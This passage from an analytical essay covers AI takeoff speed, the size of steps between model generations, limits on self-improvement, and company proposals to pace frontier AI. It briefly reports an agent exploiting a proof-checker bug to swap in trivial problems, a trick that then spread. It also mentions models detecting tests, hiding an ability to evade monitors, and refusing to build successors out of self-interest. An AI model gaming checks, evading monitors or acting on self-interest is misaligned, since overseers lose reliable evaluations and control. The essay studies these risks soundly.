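| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | o1 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | o3 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | GPT-5.1 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The gap between the bot team and the professionals did not shrink from GPT-4o to o3, then almost vanished within a year. Metaculus has evidence against crediting this to one or two better models. In spring 2026 it also ran 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt. The one with GPT-5.1 beat the one with o3 by only about 3 points per question, while the bot team had gained 19 points on the professionals.

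Some of the gain probably came from the systems that bot makers build around the models. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of repeated forecasts. Chance may also have exaggerated the gain. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had professional forecasts on only 96 of its 348 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score that quarter runs from −28.6 to −11.4. The true gap could therefore have been little more than half the measured one.

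By summer 2026 the two teams were statistically indistinguishable. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference, which implies a 95% range of roughly −7 to 6 points, so either team could have been the stronger one. The best people were still slightly better than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

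de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and in August 2026 he wrote that they were close. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, so he isn't a neutral judge. A bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, when he wrote, and AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP.

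The forecasting results so far don't show what happens after parity. The bots gained about 1 point from spring to summer 2026, which could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The results fit either the path of Go, in which the next good version would far outperform the professionals, or that of chess, in which the lead would take years to become obvious.

It may also be hard to recognise a far better forecaster. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster's hit rate means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions are, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. Luck also decides some events, such as fair coin tosses, and a superhuman forecaster would predict those no better than a good one.

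### How well do these cases carry over to general ability?

Games are unusually easy to learn by practice. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator of its task, and it played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, each with a clear winner. A Metaculus forecasting bot, by contrast, gets a few hundred questions in a season and may wait months for the answers. Programming and mathematics are closer to Go, since a computer can check many of the results, while choosing a research direction is closer to forecasting. Fast progress just above human level therefore seems more likely in the parts of AI research where a computer can check the results.

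A large lead in rating can also be a modest lead in other terms. DeepMind put the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master at three handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. With that head start, AlphaGo Lee would have had about an even chance against a program that otherwise beats it more than 99% of the time. Elo measures how reliably one player beats another, and a small advantage on every move can win nearly every game. Most work isn't a contest with a winner and a loser, so the same advantage might make much less difference there.

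Success in a single field is also weak evidence of general ability. Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2006 and still only play chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that people could not adapt the engines before AlphaZero to other problems without a great deal of work. There is a selection effect too, because Go and chess are well-known cases as a result of AI's success in them. DeepMind also spent an exceptional amount. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

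With those cautions, the two games allow a check on the AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence, two median-to-best gaps above the best human. None of the sources makes this comparison. It uses a 2200-rated player as the median chess professional and Greenblatt's 1,000th-best player as the median Go professional:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Median professional (stand-in) | 2200 | 2400 |
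| Best human | 2882 | about 3,685 |
| Threshold for superintelligence | 4246 | about 6,255 |
| Best program | 3558 (2020) | 5,185 (2017) |
| Share of the distance covered | 50% | 58% |

Neither program would count as superintelligent at its game, even though no person has a realistic chance of beating it. The true thresholds are probably even higher, because the project defines the median professional as an ordinary college applicant with training, who would presumably be weaker than these stand-ins. Either the definition is very demanding or Elo is a poor unit for it, and the draws in chess suggest that Elo is at least part of the problem. Either way, AI can become unbeatable by people long before it meets this definition.

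In Go, Master covered nearly half of the distance from the best human to the threshold in a single version. But it used at least 22 times the training compute of AlphaGo Lee, or 1.3 OOMs more, while a named version of a language model in 2026 adds roughly 0.4 OOMs of effective compute. If the 1,119 points between Lee and Master had come in steps of 0.4 OOMs, each step would have added about 340 points, and covering the whole distance would have taken 8 steps. Master also had better algorithms, so its effective compute grew by more than 1.3 OOMs, and 8 is probably too low. In chess, going from the best human to the threshold at 47 points a year would take 29 yearly versions.

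## Could progress stall before superintelligence is reached?

The step counts so far assume that each generation can build a better one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

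The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this reasoning into a formal argument. He starts with an AI more intelligent than any person and ends with one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Suppose each AI can create another whose intelligence is at least δ times its own, where δ is a fixed number above 1. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, then

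number of generations = log_δ(100), rounded up

Gains of 10% per generation would take 49 generations, gains of 50% would take 12, and doublings would take 7.

The argument rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best AI that people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, the best AI that this first AI can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, which is the first AI itself. The third AI is likewise at least 10% more intelligent than the second, and so on.

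The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, and only until that kind reaches superintelligence. Chalmers's argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could use programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can create still better ones and that other abilities improve along with programming. He considers it an open question how closely different abilities are linked. If the link is weak, an AI's programming could keep improving while its other skills stayed short of superintelligence.

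Chalmers's proportionality thesis might fail because human intelligence is already near the maximum, because people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because returns diminish. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum, and he takes the possibility of diminishing returns most seriously. He later replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

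### What happens if the gains shrink?

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to a 2.5% gain, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would not exceed about 21%.

The same thing can happen in standard deviations (SDs). Suppose the first generation adds 1.2 SDs, which is Greenblatt's estimate for one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and each later generation adds 80% as much as the one before. The gains are 1.2, 0.96, 0.77 and so on, and their sum approaches

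1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 6 SDs

The total never exceeds 6 SDs, however many generations follow. Superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it is about 10 SDs above the best human, so a chain that began at the level of the best human would never get there. The table repeats the calculation, which none of the sources makes, for other rates:

| Each gain as a share of the last | Limit on the total gain | Generations needed to gain 10 SDs |
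|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 9 |
| 95% | 24 SDs | 11 |
| 90% | 12 SDs | 18 |
| 88% | 10 SDs | never reached |
| 80% | 6 SDs | never reached |

A small change in the rate can decide whether the chain succeeds, but the rate would be hard to measure early on. After three generations, the total is 2.9 SDs at the 80% rate and 3.3 SDs at the 90% rate. Nobody can measure an AI's skill in SDs precisely enough to be confident of that difference.

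A chain of generations can also stall in practice even if its total gain has no limit. For example, if the first generation gains 1.2 SDs and later ones gain a half, a third, a quarter of that amount and so on, the total takes about 2,300 generations to reach 10 SDs.

Whether gains shrink depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure, someone could almost certainly rescale that measure so that the argument fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves the proportionality thesis hard to test.

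He has two replies to the worry about diminishing returns. First, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Second, a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Extra speed would do more to help an AI meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence than the AI Futures definition.

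### The case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis may have to hold for dozens of generations, and one comparison between people can't show that it does.

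Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm is only ten times faster.
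- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Rapid growth can also end while the trend still looks strong. A well-known 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

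Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple equation for growth that levels off:

growth of A = kA − kA²/K

A is the quantity that grows, k sets the speed and K is the ceiling. Without the last term, growth would be exponential. Growth is only 1% slower than exponential when A is at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% slower when A is at 10%. If A were growing about tenfold a year, the slowdown would go from almost invisible to noticeable in roughly a year, with only one OOM left before the ceiling. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that several more OOMs remain.

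Ord points out, though, that even brief explosive growth could raise capabilities by many orders of magnitude if the ceiling were far enough away. He also notes that several recent models of self-improving AI measure how efficiently it runs, not how intelligent it is. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour but don't show how far intelligence itself could rise.

Most of Thorstad's evidence is about speed. He argues against growth that keeps accelerating over many OOMs, but a chain doesn't need to accelerate. Twenty versions that each added 0.4 OOMs would cover 8 OOMs even if they took several decades to arrive. The estimated distance to superintelligence also already accounts for his point about computing power, because the conversion from OOMs to SDs assumes that each equal gain in skill takes another tenfold increase in effective compute. His argument is stronger against long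 chains than short ones, because a small decline in returns compounds over many generations, and he grants that harder research may not seriously threaten modest advances beyond current knowledge.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar case in 2016, suggesting that machines might run into diminishing returns or a fundamental limit on intelligence, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that Walsh doubted runaway growth but did not argue that AI would fail to surpass people. Predictions of a plateau can also be wrong. The 2018 review describes Theodore Modis's attempt to fit a levelling-off curve to the history of complexity in the universe. His curve implied that the growth of complexity should have peaked around 1990.

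Defenders of rapid growth have replied to these objections. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Genewein and colleagues address the claim that research gets harder. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but if the effective compute available for research grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

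That reply covers only the thinking part of research, since extra researchers still have to wait for experiments. Thorstad also stresses that ideas get harder to find because of the problems themselves, no matter who works on them. The disagreement is then about whether AI labour grows faster than the research gets harder, which the returns parameter r measures.

### How much can software still improve?

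Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software could improve after AI fully automates AI research. There must be some limit, since no program could give a basic calculator the abilities of a top expert. They assume the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so thirty years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) takes about 10^24 operations. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce this by 4 orders of magnitude. They give a range of 2 to 6.

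They then list ways to do better than human learning:

| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a system as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 times |
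| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from comparing the brain with a language model. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, if it receives one a second. Language models are typically trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule that would give a model with one parameter per synapse two million times as much data as the brain. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

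Multiplying the gains gives about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but the top of the range is reduced to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

These figures involve a lot of guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden say. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is 2 OOMs over three years, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2. The assumed 10^28 operations may also be too many. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, and if a model trained with 10^26 could automate research, the gap to human learning would be only 2 OOMs. The total would then be 6 to 12 OOMs.

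Data accounts for about 8.5 of the 14 OOMs at the top of their list. This fits Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which suggests that better data may be behind most software progress. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of the yearly rate of software progress by almost an OOM. The room left for progress may therefore depend as much on finding or making better data as on inventing algorithms.

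The 6 to 16 OOMs and the distance to superintelligence are measured from different starting points. Davidson and Houlden start with an AI that matches the average researcher at an AI company, which is about 1.5 OOMs below the best human at Greenblatt's rate for rank. Their range therefore extends about 4.5 to 14.5 OOMs above the best human. Superintelligence is 2.5 to 10 OOMs above the best human, so the bottom of their range is enough only if superintelligence is fairly close.

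In their simulation, every value from 6 to 16 is equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 65% chance that software alone could cover 8 OOMs above the best human and a 45% chance that it could cover 10. These percentages combine estimates from different sources and depend on all the guesses behind them, but they show that a software limit could plausibly stop the chain.

Progress could stall before superintelligence if the ceiling on software improvement were much lower. Suppose software could improve by a factor of 10,000 from today's level, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and AI needed 1.5 OOMs to match the best humans. The remaining 2.5 OOMs would be just enough to reach superintelligence on the most optimistic estimate of the distance. If software could improve by a factor of 10^12, 10.5 OOMs would remain, which is enough for every estimate in the range.

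Better hardware could allow more model generations after software reached its limit. If the trends Genewein and colleagues use continued, growth in spending and in computing power per dollar would together increase total computing power by about 5.7 orders of magnitude in ten years. But spending would have to grow almost 10,000-fold. If spending stayed flat, the increase would be only about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

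Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other, includes obstacles to growth such as limited energy, the heat released by computing and the difficulty of expanding production quickly, but leaves out the availability and quality of data. Epoch AI cautions that the results depend on the assumptions users choose and are not its own forecasts.

### The theoretical upper bound

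Computer science also has a theoretical upper bound on intelligence, an idealised agent called AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include AIXI's designer, Marcus Hutter, use it as the endpoint of their scale.

AIXI starts out knowing only that some computer program could simulate its surroundings. It considers every possible program and treats shorter ones as more likely. As it makes observations, it updates the probability of each program. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward across all the programs, and it explores whenever learning more is likely to increase its later reward.

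AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks. A specialised program can still beat it on a particular set of tasks.

No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. Approximations of it improve with more compute, but simple ones need enormous increases in compute for each equal gain in intelligence. AIXI therefore gives no estimate of how many orders of magnitude of improvement are available in practice.

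Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. They think this mainly because developers can speed AI up, give it more memory, copy it exactly and share what one copy learns with all the others. These advantages are a better argument that large collectives could surpass human intelligence than that a single model could far surpass the best human.

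### Bottlenecks on the way

Genewein and colleagues discuss four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. Each has its own obstacles:

| Path | What might stop it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models with more compute and data | High-quality human text runs out, or money, chips and energy stop growing fast enough | Data from simulations and AI-generated work, income from AI, greater efficiency |
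| New kinds of AI | Research gets harder, and breakthroughs are unpredictable | AI that helps with research |
| Groups of AI systems | Near-identical copies gain little from working together, or mistakes spread through the group | More specialised systems, reliable AI referees |
| AI that improves AI | Tests fail to keep up, or experiments take too long | Automated testing, better choice of experiments |

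Running out of human text would probably delay progress rather than stop it permanently. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. But a model can use extra computing time to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the best of them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in much this way.

A more fundamental obstacle would be what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. AI learns mainly from concepts that people have already worked out, so it might be unable to form important new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity.

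This is an intuition that nobody has tested at that scale. If it is right, AI could still produce ideas quickly but would have to test new concepts against the physical world, so the speed of experiments would limit progress. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system got past the barrier.

Testing may be the most serious problem for AI that improves itself, because each round of improvement needs a reliable way to tell which system is better. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged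 a boycott. If developers used a test with a similar flaw to choose the next model, scores could keep rising after real progress had stopped.

People could also stop the chain on purpose. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build more capable AI, or an AI might refuse to build a successor because that would be against its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government probably wouldn't prevent such research, for fear that another country would get there first. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect economic and military competition to make a slowdown less likely, although a serious accident could change public opinion.

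### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even an AI with unlimited intelligence would be limited in what it could do. Genewein and colleagues point out that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, that building things uses energy and materials, and that imperfect measurements make some events unpredictable. Some problems, such as playing chess perfectly, also take too much computation to solve exactly, though a program can beat every person at chess without playing perfectly.

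Limits like these don't necessarily prevent superintelligence under DeepMind's definition, because the human experts in the comparison face them too. They matter where those experts are already close to the best possible result. The AI Futures definition has a similar problem with tasks that have a maximum score. For example, if an AI needs 140 points to count as superintelligent, it can't qualify on a test marked out of 100.

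Some sceptics expect AI's effects to be fairly ordinary, a view best known from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, even human-level AI might change the world no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. This view concerns AI's effects, so it doesn't directly limit the number of model generations. Developers could train many generations of increasingly capable models while businesses and governments took decades to make full use of them.

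A related reason to doubt that AI can get far ahead of people at every task is that good human performance sometimes leaves little room for improvement. Suppose an event has a 70% chance based on the best available evidence, and a professional forecaster says 65%. Under the scoring rule Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals, a perfect forecaster with the same evidence would score only about 0.6 points higher on that question, on average. But a better forecaster might also find new evidence. If that evidence justified a 95% forecast while the professional still said 65%, the average gain would be about 26 points.

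## What sets the size of each step?

Suppose an AI company made 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress in its first year of fully automated research, which is Greenblatt's median guess. If the company trained four new models that year, each would add 1.5 OOMs on average. If it trained twelve, each would add 0.5. At his rate of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, each of the four would be 1.8 SDs more skilled than the model that helped to align it, and each of the twelve only 0.6 SDs more skilled. The step size is the year's progress divided by the number of generations in the year:

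**step size = progress per year ÷ generations per year**

Each step is larger when research moves faster and smaller when developers train new models more often. Training time limits how often a developer can replace its best model. Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, though companies or governments could deliberately set limits.

### How long does one round of improvement take?

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle the generation time. In AI research, a model helps make improvements that lead to a better model, which can then help with the next improvements. The generation time depends on what the AI is improving. A new scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, can be ready in seconds. Better pretraining takes months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could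 take decades.

The fastest loops probably can't produce much progress by themselves. Ord expects an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold to make some gains and then stop improving, because the underlying model would stay the same.

Generation time differs from doubling time, which is what Davidson and Houlden use in their forecast. If capability rises from A_(n−1) to A_n in a generation that lasts T_n, then

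doubling time = T_n ÷ log₂(A_n ÷ A_(n−1))

A forecast of how fast AI capability doubles does not determine the number of generations. A company that doubles its AI's capability with each monthly generation has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it with a new generation every two months. Over a year, the first company goes through 12 generations of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) each, and the second goes through 6 generations of 0.6 OOMs each.

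Generation time also determines how long progress can keep accelerating. Ord uses an example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over improving them. From then on, each doubling also makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, with infinitely many completed after four years.

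Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If generations have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any given period, so capability stays finite however much each one adds.

Ord thinks a minimum doubling time is very likely. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. The acceleration ends after just under four years, but growth continues at 12 doublings (3.6 orders of magnitude) a year. Ord finds a similar path plausible for AI research, where growth accelerates while automation shortens the loop, then becomes fast but steady exponential growth, and then plateaus.

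Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress can speed up further only if each generation adds more than the last. Any forecast of long-lasting acceleration therefore implies that the steps eventually get larger. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then estimate step sizes without relying on product names.

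### Training runs as a brake

A better training method makes AI more capable only after a developer has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need to train new models as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with limited computing power for experiments.

The delay matters more as research gets faster. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software at first doubles about every 11 days. It would double about eight times during a three-month training run, so the finished model would be about 2.5 OOMs behind the latest methods. This is a rough calculation that neither source makes. Until the run finished, the older model would have to do all the research, and the next run would then incorporate three months of improvements at once. Long training runs therefore slow progress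 and make each step larger.

When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in August 2026, they lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs to account for the time that training runs take. The same update moved their dates for automated coding slightly earlier, so allowing for training runs slowed the takeoff they predicted but did not delay its start.

Forethought responds that developers could keep shortening their training runs. It estimated in 2025 that training efficiency for language models was doubling about every six months. A developer that used the whole gain to save time could cut a three-month run to six weeks after half a year and to about three weeks after a year, and automated researchers might make these cuts much sooner. But as Ord points out, the run would presumably reach a minimum length eventually.

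A developer can also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Forethought cites an analysis of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding in which a single innovation often improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5-fold would, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. These gains are equivalent to 0.7 to 2 OOMs of training compute, but only for particular kinds of task.

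### Shorter runs or stronger models?

When training becomes more efficient, a developer can get an equally good model sooner or a better model in the same time, and companies do both. Forethought describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of using efficiency to provide existing performance faster and more cheaply.

With the same chips and methods, halving the length of a training run halves its effective compute, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. But a shorter run can start later and still finish on the same day, so it can use newer methods.

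The table shows how these effects balance in a year with 6 OOMs of software progress. The calculation, which doesn't appear in any of the sources, assumes that the developer has a fixed number of chips, trains one model at a time and can't change its methods during a run. The last column compares the model finished at the end of the year with one from a three-month run that used the methods available at the start of the year.

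| Runs in the year | Length of each run | Step size | Strength of the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 OOMs | +3.3 OOMs |
| 4 | 3 months | 1.5 OOMs | +4.5 OOMs |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.5 OOMs | +5.0 OOMs |
| 52 | 1 week | 0.12 OOMs | +4.8 OOMs |

Monthly runs produce the strongest model. Longer runs use methods that are out of date by the time the runs finish, and weekly runs are too short to make full use of the newest methods.

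Under the same assumptions, if software improves by s OOMs a year, the best length for a run is about 0.43 ÷ s years, or about five months at 1 OOM a year and 26 days at 6 OOMs a year. Because runs get shorter as research speeds up, the step is 0.43 OOMs however fast progress is.

This is very close to the 0.4 OOMs that a named version added in 2026, although that could be a coincidence. Real developers run many experiments alongside their main training run and can change their methods partway through. They also need time for testing and preparation, however short the run is. If that work took a month between 26-day runs, each step would be about 0.9 OOMs at 6 OOMs a year. Still, the calculation gives some reason to doubt that a fast takeoff would consist of only a few huge steps, because a company that only wanted the strongest possible model would usually do better to train more often.

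### Models that keep learning

Counting training runs makes sense only if models stay the same after training. Ord notes that some feedback loops in AI research have no clearly separate generations, for example when an AI finds ways to fine-tune its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model that kept learning from its work after release would change continually, much as Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*.

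Suppose daily updates to such a model added 0.5 OOMs over a month. Its effective compute would grow by about 4% a day, too little for anyone to call the result a new generation. A count of training runs would show one model, although there had been thirty slightly different ones. Because any update could affect the model's goals, the count would understate the number of changes that matter for an alignment chain.

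The practical step size would then depend on how often the developer tested the model thoroughly. If it compared the model each week with a copy it had already checked, each step would be about 0.12 OOMs. With monthly tests, each step would be 0.5 OOMs.

### Competition and waiting periods

Some of the companies that set the pace of AI progress now say it is too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.

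Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei, its CEO, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure investors and competitors put on AI companies. Amodei said the wait might get longer over time.

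If each model had to wait before helping to build the next one, the wait would set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. That would prevent endless acceleration, but it wouldn't limit how much each model improves on the last. A 14-day wait would lengthen a generation by less than a fifth at the 2026 pace of one new Fable version every two and a half months. Older models could also keep working on improvements during the wait.

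Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards. This could make the next step larger, because a run that starts later can use newer methods. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 23 points a year on the company's capability index. At that rate, six weeks of research adds about 2.7 points, more than half the gain from one Fable version to the next. The effect may be smaller because the company moved some staff to security and monitoring during the delay.

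### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposals would limit capability itself. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects that as models improve, today's main methods of checking alignment will become less reliable and models will get better at noticing when they are being tested.

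Pachocki hopes that a first limit would lead to a series of limits, each with its own condition for going further. The gap between limits would then cap the size of a step, at least as measured by loss. For example, if the limits were 0.03 apart, developers improving at the recent rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI would reach a new one every two to three months.

But Pachocki gives no number for the first limit or for the gap between limits. He expects new capabilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't propose that range as a limit. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) reports that several people who defended the idea online stressed that it wasn't yet a specific proposal.

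Eight days after Pachocki's article, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but their proposal has no numerical limit either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow".

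A limit relative to people would be hard to turn into a limit on loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss graph. The limit on AI would also rise as better AI tools made people more capable, unless it compared AI with people using the technology of a fixed year, as DeepMind's definition of superintelligence does.

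### Objections and alternatives

Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight and is eager to work on shared measures. But he has three objections to limits based on loss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, summarises them. Loss doesn't show the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

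The last objection seems the most serious. If Ivanov's estimate of progress at a fixed loss applies to the leading companies, each could take several more steps, at about half the usual speed, without crossing the limit.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The limits would then depend on more than how well a model predicts text. A developer might have to hold back a model that was only slightly more capable overall but much better at evading monitors. Such a measure fits the purpose of the limits better. However, it would require reliable tests of evasion, and a model that can evade monitors might be able to hide that ability.

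Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 18, the one that splits it into 20 tokens has an average loss of 0.9 and the one that splits it into 30 has an average of 0.6. Companies could correct for this, but they would have to agree on how. Mowshowitz argues that progress within each company's own series of models matters most at first. A limit on the size of a step might be easier to agree on than a common ceiling, because it requires comparing only models from the same company.

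In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without giving up much useful capability. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its score.

Stein-Perlman also objects that research would continue while developers waited at a limit. After a six-month wait, the next model could be 0.5 to 0.6 OOMs further ahead than without the wait if progress ran at 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year, or 3 OOMs further ahead if it ran at 6 OOMs a year. A limit meant to keep steps small could then lead to an unusually large one as soon as developers lifted it. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue.

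He would prefer to cap computing power, which would slow the research as well. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, work out what such a cap should cover. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they suggest a narrower one so that companies could use the rest of their computing power for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. They would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their work.

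If a cap on compute halved the rate of progress and a company trained new models as often as before, each step would be half as large. But the company could instead save its allowance for one big training run, so guaranteeing small steps would require a separate rule about step size.

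## Is a chain of few steps or of many safer for alignment?

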